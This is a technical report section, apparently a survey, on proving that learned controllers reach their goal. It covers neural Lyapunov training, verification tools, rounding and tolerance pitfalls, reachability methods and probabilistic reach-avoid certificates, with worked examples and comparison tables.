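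That stage trains $V$ to approximate the solution of Zubov's equation from the previous section, which reaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. The version used here is $W = \tanh(aU)$, where $U$ is again the total cost along the future path and $a$ is a positive constant. Instead of following every path to the goal to compute $U$, the program simulates a short time $T$ and uses the network's own value at the end:

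$$W(x) = \tanh\bigl(aC + \tanh^{-1}W(y)\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the state reached from $x$ after time $T$, and $C$ is the cost built up on the way, found by integrating a power of the distance to the goal. If $aC$ is 0.02 and the network gives 0.5 at $y$, the target at $x$ is $\tanh(0.02 + 0.549) \approx 0.515$. About 50 simulation steps of a thousandth of a second are often enough. Other terms in the loss penalise errors in Zubov's equation, push the policy towards actions that lower $V$, and keep $V$ near 1 on the edge of a box twice the size of the training box.

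The choice of samples matters just as much. Training only on states outside the current estimate of the region tends to shrink the estimate towards the goal, while training only on states inside gives no reason to enlarge it. When there are several variables, almost all random samples from a box fall outside the region. In the cart-pole problem, where a cart balances an upright pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box. Li and colleagues therefore use gradients to find one batch of states where $V$ is below a chosen level and another where it is close to 1.

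The program also enlarges the box at intervals. It simulates paths that start inside the current estimate, extends the box to include the farthest states on the paths that converged, and then adds a small margin. For a mass pushed by a limited force, the box grew from 1 unit on either side of the goal to 27.6 in position and 9.6 in speed.

The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training. The network's value at the goal is only approximately zero, so the check covers a band $c_1 \le V \le c_2$ and leaves out the small set below $c_1$. If $V$ falls throughout the band and no path can leave through the side of the box, every path from $V \le c_2$ enters $V \le c_1$ in finite time and stays there. This proves arrival at any goal set that contains $V \le c_1$. In the two- and four-variable systems, the set left out filled less than 0.1% of the certified region.

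On the cart-pole, counterexample-guided training never succeeded without the first stage, and the two-stage method never succeeded with random samples. The first stage alone produced policies whose simulated paths all converged in every run, but none of the functions trained with them passed formal verification, so none could serve as a certificate.

*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) reverses the order of the stages. It first uses counterexamples to find a working policy and candidate across the whole region of interest, then changes the loss to enlarge the region of attraction.

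### Training on the verifier's bounds

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second weakness, the difficulty of verification. A verifier computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states, and the bound can be positive even when every state in the box satisfies the condition. Counterexample-guided training does not tighten this bound, so certified training includes it in the loss.

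For a box $\mathcal B$ of states and a level $c$, they define the violation at $x$ as

$$h(x) = \min\bigl\{c - V(x),\ \max(0,\, V(g(x)) - (1-\kappa)V(x)) + s(x)\bigr\},$$

where $s(x)$ is how far the next state lands outside $\mathcal B$, added up over the coordinates. If $V(x) \ge c$, the first part is at most zero and nothing else is required. Otherwise, $h(x) \le 0$ means that the step removes at least the fraction $\kappa$ of $V$ and stays in the box.

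The program divides $\mathcal B$ into smaller boxes $D_1, \dots, D_n$ and computes a bound $\bar h(D_i)$ that is at least as large as $h$ anywhere in $D_i$. The loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\max(0,\, \bar h(D_i)+\varepsilon) + \lambda\max(0,\, h(x_i)+\varepsilon)\Bigr] + L_{\text{size}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the worst state that gradient ascent finds in $D_i$, $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, and $\lambda$ is a small weight. Since the bound comes from ordinary arithmetic on the network's parameters, gradient descent can lower it like any other loss.

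$L_{\text{size}}$ prevents a trivial solution in which $V$ is above $c$ almost everywhere, so nearly every state satisfies the requirement but the certified region is tiny. The program draws random states from the box and penalises high values of $V$ if too few of the states have $V < c$.

Splitting the boxes tightens the bounds. For example, $x^2 - x$ is negative everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, but bounding each term separately over that interval gives an upper bound of $0.81 - 0.1 = 0.71$, which is too loose to prove it. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the bound is $0.25 - 0.3 = -0.05$, which proves the function is negative there. Between 0.8 and 0.9 the bound is still $+0.01$, so that interval needs another split. After each pass through the data, the program splits each box whose bound is still positive, along the coordinate that leaves the lowest loss. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the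 number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

The final verifier can start from the training boxes. The hardest test was a drone that senses its surroundings only through lidar. Its model has eight variables, four for the true state and four for the errors in the drone's estimate of it. Verification took 0.8 hours when it started from the training boxes and hadn't finished after 12 hours when it started from scratch. The network of Yang and colleagues took 8.9 hours to verify, and its certified region was 164 times smaller. The larger region still fills only about a thousandth of the box under study.

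Training takes longer than with the older method. For the drone with full state information, training time rose from 8 minutes to 1.5 hours while verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, so the total time was slightly longer.

The table compares the sizes of the regions. Units differ between rows, so sizes can be compared only within a row. Everything in the Yang and Shi columns has a formal proof.

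| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues (2025) | Check on the 2025 region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 2,950 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 122 | Formal proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | None | 1.35 | 306 | Formal proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | None | 47.0 | 19,100 | Gradient search |
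| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 6.6 million | Gradient search |
| Same drone, lidar only | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | None | None |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | None | None | 1.2 billion | Simulated paths |

Much of the difference comes from the boxes. Shi and colleagues fix the cart-pole's box at one unit on either side of the goal in all four variables, which limits any certified region inside it to a volume of 16. The box in the 2025 method grew to a volume of about 48,000. That method also works in continuous time, where verification is harder. Proving its cart-pole result took about 21 hours, compared with 2.7 seconds for the smaller discrete-time region.

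The largest numbers in the table are unproven. For the twelve-variable drone, more than a million simulated paths all converged, but longer searches often found states where $V$ did not decrease, so the function isn't a certificate. For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues did prove that one smaller sublevel set is forward-invariant. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) says that counterexample-guided training with exact verification scales to six to twelve state variables.

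### When a network does better than a quadratic

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared five network designs for $V$ against a fixed quadratic, $V = x^\top Px$, on the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle. They ran each design five times with different random seeds. All six used the same kind of policy network, with 177 parameters, and the networks for $V$ had between 321 and 342 parameters.

They measured each region twice. The first measurement starts from a proof that $V$ falls throughout the training square. The program then finds the lowest value of $V$ among the states just outside the square that one step from inside could reach. Every sublevel set below that value lies inside the square and is forward-invariant, because a step from the set to outside the square would have to raise $V$.

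The second measurement is taken after region expansion, which needs no retraining. The verifier checks a square ring around the region already proved, then the next ring, and stops at the first failure. The program then recomputes the largest sublevel set that fits inside the expanded region. The table gives mean areas, with failed runs counted as zero.

| Form of $V$ | Pendulum | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking | Path tracking, expanded |
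|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Fixed quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network, $\varepsilon\lVert x\rVert_1$ added | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Plain network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Convex network, $\varepsilon\lVert x\rVert^2$ added | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Plain network, $\varepsilon\lVert x\rVert_1$ added | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

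On the pendulum, PLNet's region was more than twice as large as the quadratic's. On path tracking, PLNet's region was only slightly larger, and after expansion the quadratic's was more than twice as large as PLNet's. The verifier could extend the quadratic's proof to 6.4 units from the goal on average, compared with 4.0 for PLNet. Training had shaped PLNet only on and slightly beyond the original square, which may be why it worked less well farther out. The other four networks had smaller mean regions than the quadratic in every column.

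More flexibility didn't help PLNet either. In single runs with $\mu$ fixed at 0.5, the expanded pendulum region was 1,511 when $\nu$ was 1 and 232 when $\nu$ was 16. A low ratio of $\nu$ to $\mu$ keeps the sublevel sets close to round. A long, thin set covers little area by the time it reaches the edge of the square.

This also weakens the case for the network, because training changed only the quadratic's policy and left its matrix $P$ fixed. If rounder sublevel sets account for much of PLNet's gain, a quadratic with a better $P$ might match it. The experiment shows only that PLNet can beat one particular quadratic, which may not be the best one.

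The training objective may matter more than the form of $V$. Shi and colleagues certified an area of 505, compared with PLNet's 132, for a pendulum with the same mass, length, torque limit and time step, in the same square. Their loss rewards a large region, whereas Ledesma Martin and Pauli's has no term for size and trains $V$ to fall across the whole square. Shi and colleagues also define the region so that the edge of the square can cut off part of a sublevel set, which allows a larger region.

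Shi and colleagues used a trained quadratic for $V$ on the cart-pole, the aircraft and both versions of the planar drone. They kept neural networks for the policy and, in the lidar version, for estimating the drone's state, so their largest formally verified systems didn't need a neural Lyapunov function. A trained quadratic is the sensible first candidate. A network for $V$ is worth the extra training and verification when the quadratic's certified region excludes states the agent has to start from.

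## Checking a learned function at every state

Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that if the training loss reaches zero, the candidate satisfies its conditions at every sampled state. Zero loss does not constrain the states in between. For the closed loop $g(x) = 0.5x$ with $V = x^2$, checking the decrease condition at 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 2 shows that $V$ falls by three quarters at all 1,000 samples. Three ReLU neurons can add a narrow spike to the policy, so that $g(1.401) = 1.401$ and $g$ returns to normal 0.0004 away on either side. No sample lands on the spike, so the loss stays at zero, but an agent that starts at 1.401 never moves.

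Samples can support a proof if we know how fast the change in $V$, $D(x) = V(g(x)) - V(x)$, varies from state to state. If $D$ is $-0.01$ at a sample and its slope is never steeper than 10, then $D$ is negative everywhere within 0.001 of that sample. Covering the interval from $-1$ to 1 takes about 1,000 samples. With six state variables, the same spacing takes about $10^{18}$ samples. Verifiers avoid checking that many samples by reasoning about whole boxes of states and using small boxes only where necessary.

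### The condition

A certified region is usually a sublevel set with a curved boundary, but the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier accepts only boxes. Requiring $V$ to fall throughout the box is often too strict, because a good candidate may fail in the corners. In their tutorial on the verifier, Li and colleagues instead fix a box $\mathcal B$ around the goal and a level $\rho$, and check that every state $x$ in $\mathcal B$ satisfies

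$$\bigl(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x)\in\mathcal B\bigr)\quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho.$$

Here $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1, and $V$ is continuous, zero at the goal point and positive everywhere else in the box. From any state in $\mathcal B$ with $V < \rho$, the next state is also in $\mathcal B$ and has $V < \rho$, so the same inequality applies at every later step. $V$ therefore shrinks to zero, and the path converges to the goal.

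In continuous time, a path can leave the box only by crossing its edge, so the verifier checks that $f(x,\pi(x))\cdot n(x) \le 0$ at every edge state inside the sublevel set. Here $n(x)$ is the outward normal to the edge at $x$.

### Bounding a box and splitting it

For the same closed loop without the spike, $g(x) = 0.5x$, on the box from 1 to 2, interval arithmetic bounds $V(g(x)) = 0.25x^2$ and $V(x) = x^2$ separately. It then subtracts the lowest $V(x)$ from the highest $V(g(x))$.

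| Box | Highest $V(g(x))$ | Lowest $V(x)$ | Bound on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5625 | 1 | −0.4375 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 |

The first bound is inconclusive because proving a decrease requires a negative upper bound. The true change is $-0.75x^2$, which is at most $-0.75$ on this box. The bound is loose because it combines the value of $V(g(x))$ at $x = 2$ with the value of $V(x)$ at $x = 1$. Splitting the box in half and bounding the change on each half proves that $V$ decreases on both.

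This doesn't yet prove the full condition, because the next state from 1 is 0.5, which is outside the box. The box from $-2$ to 2 contains all its next states, but it also contains the goal, which causes problems for splitting.

Repeating this procedure is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds for each box, discards the boxes it has proved, and splits the rest. It stops and returns "verified" when no boxes remain, "falsified" when it finds a violation, or "unknown" when time runs out.

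Alpha-beta-CROWN uses linear bounds, which are usually tighter than intervals. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two lines. For a ReLU whose input ranges from $\ell < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line joins $(\ell, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, and the lower line is $\alpha x$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier then works backwards from the output, substituting these lines until it has a single linear bound in terms of the state.

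On the box from 1 to 2, $0.25x^2$ is at most $0.75x - 0.5$, and $x^2$ is at least $3x - 2.25$. The change is therefore at most $1.75 - 2.25x$, which is never above $-0.5$ on the box. This proves the decrease without splitting the box, because both bounds use the same $x$.

According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The simplest way to split a box is to halve its longest side. It often works better to multiply each side's length by the size of that coordinate's coefficient in the linear bound, then halve the side with the largest product.

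### Solvers and mixed-integer programs

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a formula true. To prove that $V$ falls, we have it search for a state in the region, outside the goal, where $V$ does not fall. If it returns "unsat", no such state exists, so the condition holds. If it returns "sat", it also gives a violating state, which can be added to the training data.

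Z3, cvc5 and Yices give exact answers for polynomial formulas. A solver called dReal also handles sines and exponentials, but it needs finite bounds on every variable and sometimes returns a less definite answer. Li and colleagues say that such solvers scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead divide the region into boxes and compute an upper bound on the change in $V$ over each one with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They describe a ReLU with input $y$ and output $z$ by

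$$y = z - s,\qquad 0\le z\le ua,\qquad 0\le s\le -\ell(1-a),$$

where $a$ is either 0 or 1. If $a = 1$, then $s = 0$ and the output equals the input. If $a = 0$, the output is zero. A neuron whose input can't change sign within the box needs no such variable, so smaller boxes give easier programs. Twenty undecided neurons allow about a million on-off patterns, although the optimiser can usually rule out many at once.

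This description of the networks is exact, but the program replaces the dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds. A negative result therefore proves that $V$ decreases throughout the box, but a positive one may only mean that the bounds are loose. If $V$ contains squares, as in PLNet, the program becomes a nonconvex quadratic one, which generally takes longer to solve.

### Checking a ReLU network region by region

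A ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and in each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a program that lists every region inside a chosen domain. The program starts in one region, crosses each of its sides, and repeats this from every new region it finds. At least one neuron switches on or off at each crossing. Each further layer subdivides the existing regions, and the program can handle each region independently, so many processors can share the work.

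Both Lyapunov conditions are easier to check within one region. The lowest value of $V$ is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that $V$ is positive. The gradient of $V$ is constant, so any nonlinearity in $\dot V = \nabla V\cdot f(x)$ comes from the dynamics $f$, and the program only has to bound $f$.

For example, the system $\dot x = -x + xy$, $\dot y = -y$ has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. One candidate is $V = |x| + |y|$, a ReLU network with four neurons whose regions are the four quadrants. Where $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and $\dot V = -x + xy - y$. This is negative whenever $y \le 1$, but it is $+1$ at $(3, 2)$, so on a domain containing this point the check would reject $V$ and return a violating state.

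*Hyperlyve* proves that checking the decrease condition for such networks is co-NP-complete, as is checking positivity. The number of regions can also grow very quickly with network size. Even so, the program listed 6.4 million regions of an eight-input network in under 16 minutes, while two other exact tools hadn't finished after an hour.

The paper's three tests check the value at the goal, positivity and decrease, but not whether paths stay in the domain. For the system above, one test domain is the square from $-10$ to 10. At $(10, 10)$, $x$ grows at a rate of 90, so the path leaves the square immediately. A $V$ that decreases throughout the square proves convergence only for paths that start in a sublevel set that stays clear of the edge. The paper nevertheless treats the whole domain as certified when comparing its method with tools that certify a region of attraction. This system does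 converge from every starting state, but showing that requires a different proof.

### Formal proofs in Lean

An SMT verdict is only as reliable as the solver, which is a large program. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Cao and colleagues use both in LLM2Cert, where a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if necessary, a policy. The software turns the task into a fixed list of statements to prove, tests them at sampled states, and then sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean. If the solvers can't settle a statement, the language model tries to write a Lean proof and uses Lean's error messages to repair it. The model can't alter the statement, and the software rejects any proof that contains placeholders or extra axioms.

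One task shows why both tools are useful. Its certificate is the barrier function $B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is negative at unsafe states, unlike the barrier functions earlier in this report. $B$ therefore has to rise everywhere on the unit circle, where $B = 0$. The dynamics contain a cosine, which Z3 and Yices don't support. dReal needs bounded variables, which the task doesn't have, and cvc5 ran out of time. On its third attempt, the model wrote a Lean proof that $B$ rises on the circle at a rate of at least 0.3. The policy contributes at least 1 to that rate, a cross term subtracts at most 0.7, and the cosine term subtracts nothing because $1 + \cos x_1$ is never negative.

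LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 tasks, but only 38 of the tasks concern convergence. It verified 29 of those: 21 of 26 stability tasks and 8 of 12 region-of-attraction tasks. The other 52 successes are barrier certificates, which prove that a system avoids unsafe states but not that it reaches the goal. A local stability proof guarantees convergence from states close enough to the goal, whereas the region-of-attraction tasks require a sublevel set that contains a given set of starting states. The candidates are short formulas, so these results don't show that Lean can check large trained networks.

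For the 81 verified certificates, Cao and colleagues tried each method on its own, with 15 minutes per statement.

| Method | Polynomial systems verified (of 41) | Other systems verified (of 40) | Mean time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 | 3.7 seconds |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 579 seconds |
| Combined system | 41 | 40 | 119 seconds |

The last row is necessarily complete because the combined system had produced these 81 certificates. In that run, solvers settled 253 of the 296 statements and Lean settled the other 43, so most of the evidence still depends on the solvers being correct.

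Cao and colleagues also ran five older pipelines on the systems that each supports, 51 in total. The pipelines verified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of those results passed a strict recheck that allowed no excluded states or tolerances. The functions that failed the recheck are unproved but may still be valid. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems under the strict conditions, and the older pipelines verified two that it could not.

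### The hole around the goal

The decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero near the goal, and bounds on a box become inconclusive there. In the hand-worked example, a box from 0 to a small number $a$ has a highest $V(g(x))$ of $0.25a^2$ and a lowest $V(x)$ of 0, so the bound on the change is positive however small $a$ is. Splitting would go on forever, so most numerical verifiers leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal. If that neighbourhood has radius 0.01, interval bounds can verify the rest of the range from $-2$ to 2 with eight boxes on each side. A radius of $10^{-6}$ requires 21 boxes on each side.

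The program in *Hyperlyve* leaves a hole of $10^{-6}$. The paper reports holes of about $10^{-4}$ for Fossil 2.0 and $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet, and a rescaled radius of about 0.1 for the two-stage training method with Zubov sampling. These figures depend on the settings, and Cao and colleagues note that a published Fossil example leaves out a ball of radius 0.01.

The set that paths provably reach can be much larger than the region around the goal that the proof leaves out. Suppose $V = x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$ in continuous time, and a verifier has proved that $V$ falls everywhere in a sublevel set except within 0.01 of the goal. Inside that ball, $V$ may rise to as much as 0.01, so the proof shows only that paths end up where $V \le 0.01$, a set that extends 0.1 from the goal along the $x_1$-axis. In discrete time, a step from inside the ball could also land far outside it, so those next states need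 a separate check.

This is harmless if the goal set contains the larger set. Proving convergence to the goal point requires a second certificate near that point, such as a quadratic Lyapunov function from the linearised system. The region certified by this second function must contain the larger set.

### Tolerances and rounding

dReal's less definite answer, "δ-sat", means that some state satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the query. If the query is for a state where $D(x) \ge 0$, and the relaxation is 0.001, then a state with $D(x) = -0.0005$ can produce this answer even though $V$ falls there. With $D(x) = -0.75x^2$, every state within about 0.036 of the goal satisfies the relaxed query. A δ-sat answer therefore neither proves nor disproves the condition, but "unsat" still proves it.

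Some checks include a tolerance in the inequality. An introductory example by Li and colleagues requires $V(g(x)) - 0.9V(x) < 10^{-6}$. This guarantees a decrease in $V$ only while $V$ is above $10^{-5}$, so it proves that paths approach a tiny set around the goal, as long as they stay in the checked box. If the condition were $V(g(x)) - V(x) < 10^{-6}$, the same tolerance would allow $V$ to rise a little at every step, so the check would not prove that paths ever reach that set.

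Rounding causes a different problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound compute bounds for an idealised network with full precision, while the deployed network rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

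Away from the goal, a margin can compensate for these errors. If the proof guarantees that $V$ drops by at least 0.001 and rounding changes the next value of $V$ by at most 0.00001, $V$ still falls. Close to the goal, the drop eventually becomes smaller than the rounding error. Software verifiers can analyse the network's actual code, but they don't scale well to large networks.

### Propagating the set of reachable states

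Another way to prove arrival needs no Lyapunov function. Start with the set of all possible starting states, compute the set of states the agent could be in after each step, and stop when that set lies inside the goal. For $g(x) = 0.5x$ with starts from 1 to 2 and the goal $|x| \le 0.3$, the sets are:

| Step | Possible states | Inside the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | No |
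| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Partly |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | Yes |

The agent therefore reaches the goal within three steps from every starting state. If agents arrive at different times and then leave, they may never all be in the goal at the same time. We can still prove that each one arrives by removing the states already in the goal after each step and continuing with the rest.

Computing these sets exactly is usually intractable for nonlinear dynamics or neural policies. Li and colleagues use a verifier's bounds to enclose each set in a larger one. The proof stays valid because the larger set contains every possible state, but the next step starts from that larger set, so the error can build up. Suppose someone writes the same system as $x - 0.5x$ and bounds the two terms separately. Starting from $[1, 2]$, the computed sets are $[0, 1.5]$, $[-0.75, 1.5]$ and $[-1.5, 1.875]$. Each computed set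 is 50% wider than the last, even though the true set halves in width at every step.

The shape of the enclosure can cause the same problem. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20%. An axis-aligned box around the rotated square has to be $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square, so the computed box grows by 13% per step. If the starting square extends 1 unit from the origin along each axis, the true set extends 0.11 after ten steps and the computed box extends 3.4. Tighter shapes, linear bounds across several steps at once, and splitting the starting set all help, but splitting each of six coordinates into ten parts gives a million starting boxes.

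This method suits a fixed policy, a small starting set and a short deadline. A Lyapunov function takes more work to find, but one inequality then covers any number of steps. If an enclosure never fits inside the goal, the agent may still arrive, since the enclosure may be too loose.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the goal and also chooses the actions. Let $\ell(x)$ be at most zero in the goal set and positive outside it. In discrete time, set $W_0 = \ell$ and compute

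$$W_{k+1}(x) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \min_u W_k(f(x,u))\Bigr\}.$$

Then $W_k(x) \le 0$ exactly when some sequence of actions takes the agent from $x$ to the goal within $k$ steps. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Programs traditionally solve it on a grid, which has $10^{12}$ points for six coordinates with 100 points each. The values between grid points are approximations, so the result is only a candidate until someone bounds the error.

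Abate describes a related method that replaces the system with a finite model, which existing software can check exhaustively. The finite model can become enormous, which is one reason Abate prefers certificates.

### Dimension and run time

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of verification time. *Hyperlyve* compared its program with alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, which took first and second place in the 2026 neural-network verification competition. All three checked the same valid ReLU Lyapunov functions, with a one-hour limit. The table gives times in seconds for the check alone.

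| System | State variables | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | *Hyperlyve* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural policy | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with neural policy | 4 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic on a network | 5 | 139.7 | Over an hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic on a network | 6 | 21.8 | Over an hour | 3.4 |
| Epidemic on a network | 7 to 10 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

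Training and checking took 53 minutes for the four-variable arm and 77 seconds for the ten-variable epidemic. The arm's network for $V$ had 3,010 regions, compared with 107 for the epidemic's, and the arm's dynamics are harder to bound.

The comparison favours region enumeration, because every $V$ in it is a small ReLU network and the hole extends only $10^{-6}$ from the goal in each direction. Alpha-beta-CROWN can also check smooth functions and, unlike this program, discrete-time systems such as the eight-variable lidar drone. For systems with about ten state variables, a formal proof is realistic if the networks are small and the dynamics are easy to bound.

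### How to read a claim that a function is verified

1. Find the exact inequality. If $V$ merely never rises, the agent may stop short of the goal, and proving arrival takes a further argument such as LaSalle's principle.
2. Find the set of starting states. A box on which $V$ falls is not enough without a proof that paths stay inside it.
3. Compare the goal set with the hole, and with the larger set that paths can reach by passing through the hole.
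4. Look for the verdict on every box or statement. Timeouts, δ-sat answers and failed searches for counterexamples are not proofs.
5. Check which equations the verifier used. Some pipelines replace sines with Taylor polynomials, or the dynamics with a piecewise-linear approximation, and the proof then covers the original equations only if someone has bounded the difference. Whether those equations describe the real agent is a separate matter.
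6. Check that the agent runs the verified policy, with the same parameters, action limits and number format.
7. Read the statement that the software proved. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem describes the intended system and goal.

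## Certifying arrival when outcomes are random

An agent that starts twice from the same state can reach different next states, for example because of wind or wheel slip. The closed loop then has the form $x_{t+1} = g(x_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance that is independent from step to step and has a known probability distribution.

A random walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 moves down by one with probability 0.6 and up by one with probability 0.4 at each step. It stops at 0, the goal, or at 10, which is unsafe. From 4, the walk can step to 5 and then back to 4. A function $V$ that decreased at every step of every path would need $V(5) < V(4)$ for the first step and $V(4) < V(5)$ for the second, so no such function exists. The same contradiction arises wherever noise can return the state to one it has left. When the noise is too weak to do that, $V$ may still decrease under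 every possible disturbance.

The remedy is to require a decrease on average. With $V \ge 0$ and a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the condition is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[V(g(x,w))\bigr] \le V(x) - \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ outside } G,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the disturbance. This is the Foster–Lyapunov drift condition. It makes the values of $V$ along a path a supermartingale, which is a sequence of random numbers whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above the current value.

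Every step before arrival lowers the average of $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and the average can't go below zero. The expected number of steps is therefore at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, which is finite, so the agent arrives with probability 1. For the walk, $V = x$ falls by $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ per step on average. Starting from 3, the walk takes at most $3/0.2 = 15$ steps on average to reach one end or the other, and the exact average is 12.9.

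This condition limits only the average length of a path, whereas a ranking function limits the length of every path. An average of at most 15 steps still allows up to a 10% chance that the walk is moving after 150 steps. We also can't tell from the condition which end the walk will stop at.

### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a single function that covers both arrival and safety. To prove that the agent reaches the goal without first touching an unsafe state, with probability at least $p < 1$, a continuous function $V$ has to meet four conditions:

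1. $V(x) \ge 0$ at every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ at every starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average from every state outside the goal where $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$.

For $p = 0.9$, $V$ is at most 1 at the start and at least 10 at any unsafe state, so it must grow at least tenfold before the agent reaches an unsafe state.

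Ville's inequality bounds the probability $q$ that $V$ reaches $\lambda = 1/(1-p)$ before the agent reaches the goal. To derive the bound, suppose we follow $V$ until either event happens, then hold its value fixed. The average of this process never exceeds its starting value, which is at most 1. The paths where $V$ reaches $\lambda$ contribute at least $q\lambda$ to the average, and the other paths contribute at least 0. So $q\lambda \le 1$, which means $q \le 1-p$.

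The fixed drop $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the agent eventually reaches either the goal or the level $\lambda$, by the same counting argument that bounded the expected number of steps. So with probability at least $p$, the agent reaches the goal while $V$ is still below $\lambda$, and it avoids every unsafe state on the way because $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in those states.

Noise can push the agent out of a sublevel set of its Lyapunov function, which can't happen in a system without noise, but the chance of climbing from one level to a much higher one is small. The method can't prove $p = 1$ when there is an unsafe set, because $1/(1-p)$ would be infinite. If there is no unsafe set, requiring the average decrease everywhere outside the goal proves that the agent arrives with probability 1.

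### How much the bound gives away

One candidate for the walk is $V = 1.4^x$. Each step multiplies $V$ by an average of $0.6/1.4 + 0.4 \times 1.4 = 0.9886$, a fall of about 1.1%. Because $V$ falls on average and is $1.4^7 = 10.54$ times as large at the unsafe state as at the start, the chance of failure is at most $1/10.54$, or 9.5%. The exact chance is 4.2%.

Other functions close most of the gap:

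| $V$ | Average change per step | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4^x$ | Falls by at least 0.016 | 9.49% |
| $1.4^x - 1$ | Falls by at least 0.016 | 6.25% |
| $1.5^x$ | None | 5.85% |
| $1.5^x - 1$ | None | 4.19% |
| $1.5^x - 1 + 0.01x$ | Falls by 0.002 | 4.24% |

The proof of Ville's inequality counts successful paths as contributing 0 to the average of $V$. With $V = 1.4^x$, each one contributes 1, because $V(0) = 1$. Subtracting 1 from $V$ makes that contribution 0 without affecting the decrease. The rest of the gap comes from the average decrease, since any decrease beyond what the proof needs leaves the final average further below the starting value.

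The function $1.5^x - 1$ has neither problem, and its bound is exact. But it doesn't fall on average, so it can't prove that the walk ever stops. To prove that the walk stops, we can use $V = x$ as a second function or add a small multiple of $x$, as in the last row, which loosens the bound by only 0.05 percentage points. In larger systems, nobody knows the exact function, and a search over polynomials or neural networks finds one with a looser bound. A certified failure chance of 9.5% is therefore an upper limit, not an estimate.

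### The success probability as a certificate

Divided by its value at 10, $1.5^x - 1$ is the exact chance of failure from each state. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, published in *Automatica* in 2026, uses the same idea for general systems. The certificate is a function $v$ that never exceeds the chance of success, and it has to satisfy:

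- $v(x_0) \ge p$ at the starting state;
- $v(x) \le \mathbb E[v(g(x,w))]$ at every safe state outside the goal;
- $v \le 1$ in the goal;
- $v \le 0$ at every unsafe state.

Suppose the agent reaches either the goal or an unsafe state with probability 1. Then a bounded $v$ with these properties exists if and only if the agent succeeds with probability at least $p$. The "if" part holds because the true success probability, as a function of the state, is then such a $v$. So if a search for $v$ fails, either the agent succeeds with probability less than $p$ or the search didn't cover the right functions.

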